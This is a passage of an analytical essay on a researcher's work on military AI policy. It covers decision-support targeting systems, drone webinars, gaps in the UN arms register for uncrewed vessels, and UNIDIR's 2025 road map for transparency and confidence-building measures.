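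The boundary is also difficult to apply to the raid, because Grand-Clément excludes target selection but her first upstream task is to identify "the most relevant targets" and her second is to choose the weapons. If software ranks ten buildings and an officer approves the first, it is hard to say that the software only analysed the targets and the officer alone selected one. She is not entirely consistent about the later stages either, since she rules out the assessment that follows an attack but lists estimates of battle damage among the expected capabilities.

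This makes the phrase "beyond weapons" misleading for part of the list. Lavender and Maven are on the boundary between weapons and other uses, and they are among the most controversial military uses of AI, so her suggestion that upstream uses attract less controversy cannot apply to all 18 tasks. It fits maintenance, transport and document summaries much better. The overlap still helps her larger argument, because a discussion limited to the last step before firing would miss much of what determines whom an army attacks.

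International discussion has moved in the direction she recommended. According to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a summary of its 2026 yearbook chapter, the discussion has widened since 2023 to include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine have drawn attention to decision support. The timing does not show that she caused the change, but her work has reached specialists. Human Rights Watch cites it twice, and the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites it on the range of tasks for which armed forces find AI appealing.

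### Whether a wider agenda weakens work on weapons

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have reason to be wary of widening the discussion to military AI as a whole. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023) reports that in March 2023 US officials called a ban on such weapons premature and too narrow, and preferred non-binding best practices for all military AI. A government that does not want a treaty can thus present a wider agenda as more ambitious. Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?*, written before a 2024 summit on responsible military AI, urged states not to let such initiatives distract them from binding rules. Every additional forum also needs diplomats to attend it, and Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* warns that overlapping talks could lead to process fatigue and a loss of focus.

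A treaty on autonomous weapons alone would probably not cover Lavender or Maven. Both count as decision support because a person approves the target, however briefly. Project Ploughshares says in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that international discussions have paid too little attention to such systems. SIPRI (2025) suggests that states may be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with those on other military AI. Even Stop Killer Robots wants action on decision support, so it mainly objects to non-binding talks that could delay a treaty.

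Human Rights Watch supports a separate treaty on autonomous weapons and asks states to begin their wider talks on military AI with the uses that most endanger civilians, especially those in decisions about force. Grand-Clément lists her 18 tasks without ranking them and asks diplomats to consider them all. That works for a survey, but negotiators would quickly run out of time if they gave staff rotas as much attention as target analysis.

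## Proposals for transparency and confidence-building, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 Grand-Clément worked more on what governments could tell one another about drones, uncrewed vessels and military AI. She co-wrote two of the three main texts and was the sole author of the third, which summarises other people's views.

### The drone webinars of 2024

UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held three webinars on drones between 2 July and 5 September 2024. Portugal paid for them. In *Armed and dangerous?*, Grand-Clément summarized the speakers' main points and noted that these were not necessarily her own views.

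The speakers on terminology explained that even UN bodies use different names and classifications for drones. Classifications based on technical features also go out of date as the technology changes. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism avoids this by classifying drones according to the threat they pose and the damage they can do.

Speakers at the second webinar weighed the benefits of drones against their risks. Drones can deliver aid, help clear unexploded munitions and record violations of the laws of war. The speakers saw little sign that the precision of drones spares civilians in practice, as it should. They also worried about commercial components that escape export controls and end up in weapons, and about armed groups that use drones for smuggling, propaganda and attacks. They shared the concern that drones lower the threshold for using force, and even an unarmed drone can contribute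 to the use of force by finding targets.

At the third webinar, the speakers complained that governments handle the export of drones and their use as separate subjects. The Arms Trade Treaty is the main exception, and a 2016 joint declaration that tried to connect the two has stalled. The proposed actions fell into four groups:

- Governments could make full use of existing mechanisms and improve them, for example by updating definitions, export risk assessments and reporting forms.
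- They could consider commercial and military drones together, and do the same with export and use.
- They could bring companies and civil society into the talks, and hold talks at regional and national level as well.
- They could agree on what "accountability", "oversight" and "transparency" mean for drones, and compile an inventory of good practice.

Most of these are suggestions to examine something, with no deadline or responsible government named. Updating the definitions in reporting systems is the easiest to turn into a specific proposal, and Grand-Clément and two colleagues made one for vessels the following February.

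### Uncrewed vessels and the UN Register

García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025) addressed *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* to the experts then reviewing the UN Register of Conventional Arms. States report to the Register each year in seven categories, from battle tanks to missiles. According to UNODA, 175 states have reported at least once, and the Register captures an estimated 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Annual participation is much lower, with UNODA (2026) counting 75 reports in 2025 and 71 in 2024.

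García García and colleagues used public sources covering 2019 to 2024 to identify 60 military programmes for uncrewed vessels in 17 countries. Almost half of the vessels carried weapons or could do so. The researchers also verified 43 attacks, with the annual number rising from one in 2019 to at least 22 in 2024. All but two took place in the Black Sea or the Red Sea, so the increase mainly reflects two conflicts and is weak evidence of a trend elsewhere. The total is also hard to interpret because the methodology describes all 43 as attacks by armed vessels, while the analysis puts the armed share of incidents at 74 per cent.

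The Register's sixth category, "Warships", covers armed vessels with a standard displacement of at least 500 tonnes, and lighter ones equipped to launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. García García and colleagues found no uncrewed vessel over 500 tonnes among those for which they had a weight. Most of the armed vessels in that group displaced between one and ten tonnes and carried missiles with a range under 11 kilometres. The missile figure is less certain than the weight figure because developers often disclosed only that a vessel carried "explosives".

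In an invented example, one country sells another 20 uncrewed boats, each displacing six tonnes and carrying missiles with a range of 10 kilometres. The boats are far too light to qualify by weight, and their missiles don't meet the 25-kilometre range that would otherwise qualify them. The missiles also fall outside the Register's missile category, which has the same general threshold. Both governments can file complete and truthful reports without revealing the sale to a neighbour who reads them.

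The same boats would count as warships if they carried missiles with a range of 40 kilometres. Turkey's Marlin qualifies because it has fired a missile with a range of 40 to 50 kilometres. But the neighbour would not know that the 20 "warships" had no crews unless one of the governments described the model in an optional column that many governments leave blank. Explosive boats that ram their targets fit the category even less well, because they have no separate missile or torpedo whose range could count.

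García García and colleagues offered the experts four options. They did not state every advantage and drawback, so the table adds the more obvious ones.

| Option | Benefit | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the thresholds and ask states to say when a vessel is uncrewed | Simple, and would identify vessels such as the Marlin | Nearly all armed uncrewed vessels would remain below the thresholds |
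| Lower the thresholds for all warships | Would cover many more uncrewed vessels | More reporting work; would bring in crewed coastal patrol boats; unlikely to win consensus |
| Rename the category and add a subcategory for armed uncrewed vessels | Leaves the rules for crewed warships alone and follows the precedent for drones | States would have to agree on new technical criteria |
| Create a separate category for armed uncrewed vessels | Easiest for readers of the Register to understand | Unlikely, because states did not do this for drones |

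García García and colleagues did not formally choose an option, but their objections leave a subcategory for lighter uncrewed vessels as the strongest. Experts reviewing the Register had already discussed this idea in 2022, and their work added supporting data. García García and colleagues did not suggest thresholds, which are probably the hardest part to negotiate. On their figures, a one-tonne minimum would cover most of the armed vessels, while a ten-tonne minimum would miss most of them. Even with the lower minimum, states would have to decide whether a speedboat that someone could fill with explosives counts as armed.

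The precedent suggests change would be slow. Expert groups began considering drones in 2009, but none recommended the new heading and description for combat aircraft until 2016, when the United Nations published them. The 2016 group also proposed that states report small arms on a separate form for a trial period before deciding whether to create an eighth category. States could run a similar trial for uncrewed vessels, though García García and colleagues don't propose it.

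It is uncertain whether the experts took up any of the four options. In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to adapt the Register's scope in line with recommendations in a 2025 report by the Secretary-General. UNODA quoted that decision in February 2026 when it asked states for their next reports, but did not mention uncrewed vessels. Its public list of categories includes drones alongside combat aircraft and attack helicopters, but the only naval category is still "Warships". This suggests that states did not rename the category, although the list may be out of date. Russia told the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that it was sceptical of attempts to expand the Register's scope, according to a United Nations transcript.

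The Arms Trade Treaty has a similar gap because its scope follows the Register's categories as they stood in December 2014. Control Arms (2026), a campaign coalition, warned that some uncrewed systems may remain outside the treaty. In March 2026, Grand-Clément gave a presentation to the treaty's working group on implementation that covered the place of uncrewed vessels in the treaty's scope. Control Arms' summary of the group's work includes a suggestion that states discuss such gaps informally.

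### What a register of hardware can show

García García and colleagues acknowledge that reports on transfers would give only a partial picture, because they omit vessels that a country builds for itself. States may report these too, but few do. The authors say this weakness affects every category, and suggest that states could discuss giving domestic production the same status as transfers.

The weakness matters more for uncrewed boats than for most weapons because these boats are cheap and easy to improvise. Ukraine built many of its own, and the Houthis in Yemen, who attacked shipping in the Red Sea, do not report to the UN. Even a perfect subcategory would therefore have missed many of the boats used in the attacks that García García and colleagues counted.

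A more fundamental objection is that the Register counts hardware and cannot show what the software does. In the earlier example, suppose states have closed the gap and the buyer reports 20 boats. A year later, it installs software that lets them choose their own targets. No boat has crossed a border, so the buyer has nothing new to report. The neighbour knows how many boats the buyer has but not whether a person decides when they fire.

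None of the four options would fix this. The form could ask whether a vessel is autonomous, but other states would have no practical way to check the answer, and an update could make it wrong the next day.

The count is still useful despite this objection. Governments created the Register to reveal dangerous build-ups of weapons, and a neighbour can plan more calmly if it knows there are 20 boats and not 200. The count also sets an upper limit on how many of the reported boats a software update could affect. Reporting is voluntary, so a government can leave out a purchase it wants to hide, but the seller's report may still reveal it. To learn how the software behaves, governments would need other measures, such as notifying one another of exercises and reporting accidents.

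### UNIDIR's 2025 road map

In 2025, UNIDIR proposed transparency and confidence-building measures for military AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The paper was its submission under General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, which addressed military AI beyond autonomous weapons and allowed governments and others to submit their views. Grand-Clément wrote the paper with Persi Paoli, Afina, Ioana Puscas, Shimona Mohan and Jessica Abowitz, and its proposals are the joint work of all six.

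Persi Paoli and colleagues begin by noting that states disagree on what "military" covers, since soldiers in some countries also guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver medical supplies. They therefore separate armed conflict from other operations that use force, support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. The distinction matters because the same image-recognition software could identify targets in a war and travellers at a border, and the law of armed conflict would apply only to the first use. Their survey of military AI also includes personnel management and medical support, which Grand-Clément had left out of her 2023 list.

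The submission divides the risks into three groups. Some of the technical risks come from data. Software trained mostly on male combatants may mistake a civilian man for a fighter, and a system that passed its tests in a desert may fail in snow. An enemy can also corrupt the training data, feed the system misleading images or overload it with requests. Like the 2023 report, the submission warns of users who trust the software too much or too little.

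The security risks include a "flash war", in which two sides' AI systems react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. Persi Paoli and colleagues call this plausible but do not cite a case. They also fear that competition will push armies to use AI before testing it properly, that armed groups will acquire it, and that AI-generated disinformation will disrupt military decisions.

The third group covers law, policy and ethics. It is unclear who should be held responsible for an unlawful attack when software misidentifies the target. Lawyers must also work out how to review a weapon whose behaviour may change after they have approved it.

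The road map has ten steps:

| Level | Steps |
|---|---|
| Global | 1. Set up a UN process on military AI |
| Regional | 2. Use regional organisations to discuss military AI; 3. Start dialogues between regions |
| National | 4. Write a national strategy; 5. Create oversight bodies and reviews; 6. Adopt transparency and accountability measures; 7. Improve the management of data; 8. Manage systems from design to disposal; 9. Train personnel; 10. Revise military procedures and rules of engagement |

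Governments could start on the seven national steps without waiting for an international agreement. The UN process is much the largest item. It could produce common principles and later voluntary norms, bring in companies and civil society, and help countries with less expertise. It could also develop confidence-building measures, for which Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest four possibilities:

- States could exchange information voluntarily. This would be cheap, but the road map does not specify what they should disclose, and nobody could easily check it.
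- They could give notice of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, so that other states do not misinterpret them. The Helsinki Final Act could set its threshold by number of troops, but AI has no obvious equivalent. If software that orders spare parts counts, governments might have to announce almost every exercise. If only autonomous weapons count, they would not have to mention AI that plans attacks.
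- Armed forces could form joint technical groups to share good practice on safety. Engineers might compare test methods without revealing secret data, although allies would find this easier than rivals, who have more reason to mistrust each other.
- States could report accidents and near misses involving AI, so that others can learn from them. This would do the most to fill the Register's gap, because it concerns how systems actually behave. But a government that reports a failure may reveal a weakness to its enemies or admit to an unlawful attack. Confidential reporting works in civil aviation partly because it protects the people who report, and the road map describes no comparable protection.

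The proposals are sensible starting points, but Persi Paoli and colleagues give no evidence that such measures would prevent a crisis involving AI. They describe their road map as "evidence-based" in the subtitle, yet most of their references are to UNIDIR's own work. Apart from UN documents, the only publication they list from outside the institute is a 2024 paper on data governance by Afina and Grand-Clément, who both co-wrote the road map.

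Because of that paper, the seventh step, on data, is the closest to Grand-Clément's other work. The confidence-building measures are closer to Puscas's work, which includes a 2023 UNIDIR study on AI risks and the path to such measures.

Persi Paoli and colleagues also respond to the worry that broad talks on military AI could weaken efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. They write that voluntary norms would not stop states from negotiating binding rules on particular uses, and that a general framework could help specialist talks stay focused. This is true in principle, but broad talks could still cause the delay campaigners fear.

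### The UN process and other dialogues

The Secretary-General submitted a report on military AI in 2025 that drew on the views of member and observer states, according to the United Nations. Informal exchanges followed in 2026. States took up part of the road map's first step by discussing the wider subject at the UN. These exchanges fell short of the regular institutional dialogue that Persi Paoli and colleagues wanted, and it is unclear whether they advanced any of the four confidence-building measures. These events are not evidence that UNIDIR caused the talks, since the Assembly had begun the process before the institute made its submission.

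Common principles may be the easiest part of the road map to agree on. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest borrowing from the guiding principles of the expert group on autonomous weapons. SIPRI reports that the group agrees, for example, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. However, the group has not settled its dispute over new rules.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023, published its proposals, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Like the UNIDIR group, it wanted armed forces to consider law and safety throughout a system's life, from design onwards. It went further by calling for humans to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues mention the pressure on nuclear-armed states to limit AI in nuclear command, but none of their ten steps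 deals with that issue.

UNIDIR also brings states, companies and researchers together in its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics. There is little record of Grand-Clément's part in it, and Persi Paoli and colleagues credit the resulting 2024 paper to Afina and Persi Paoli.
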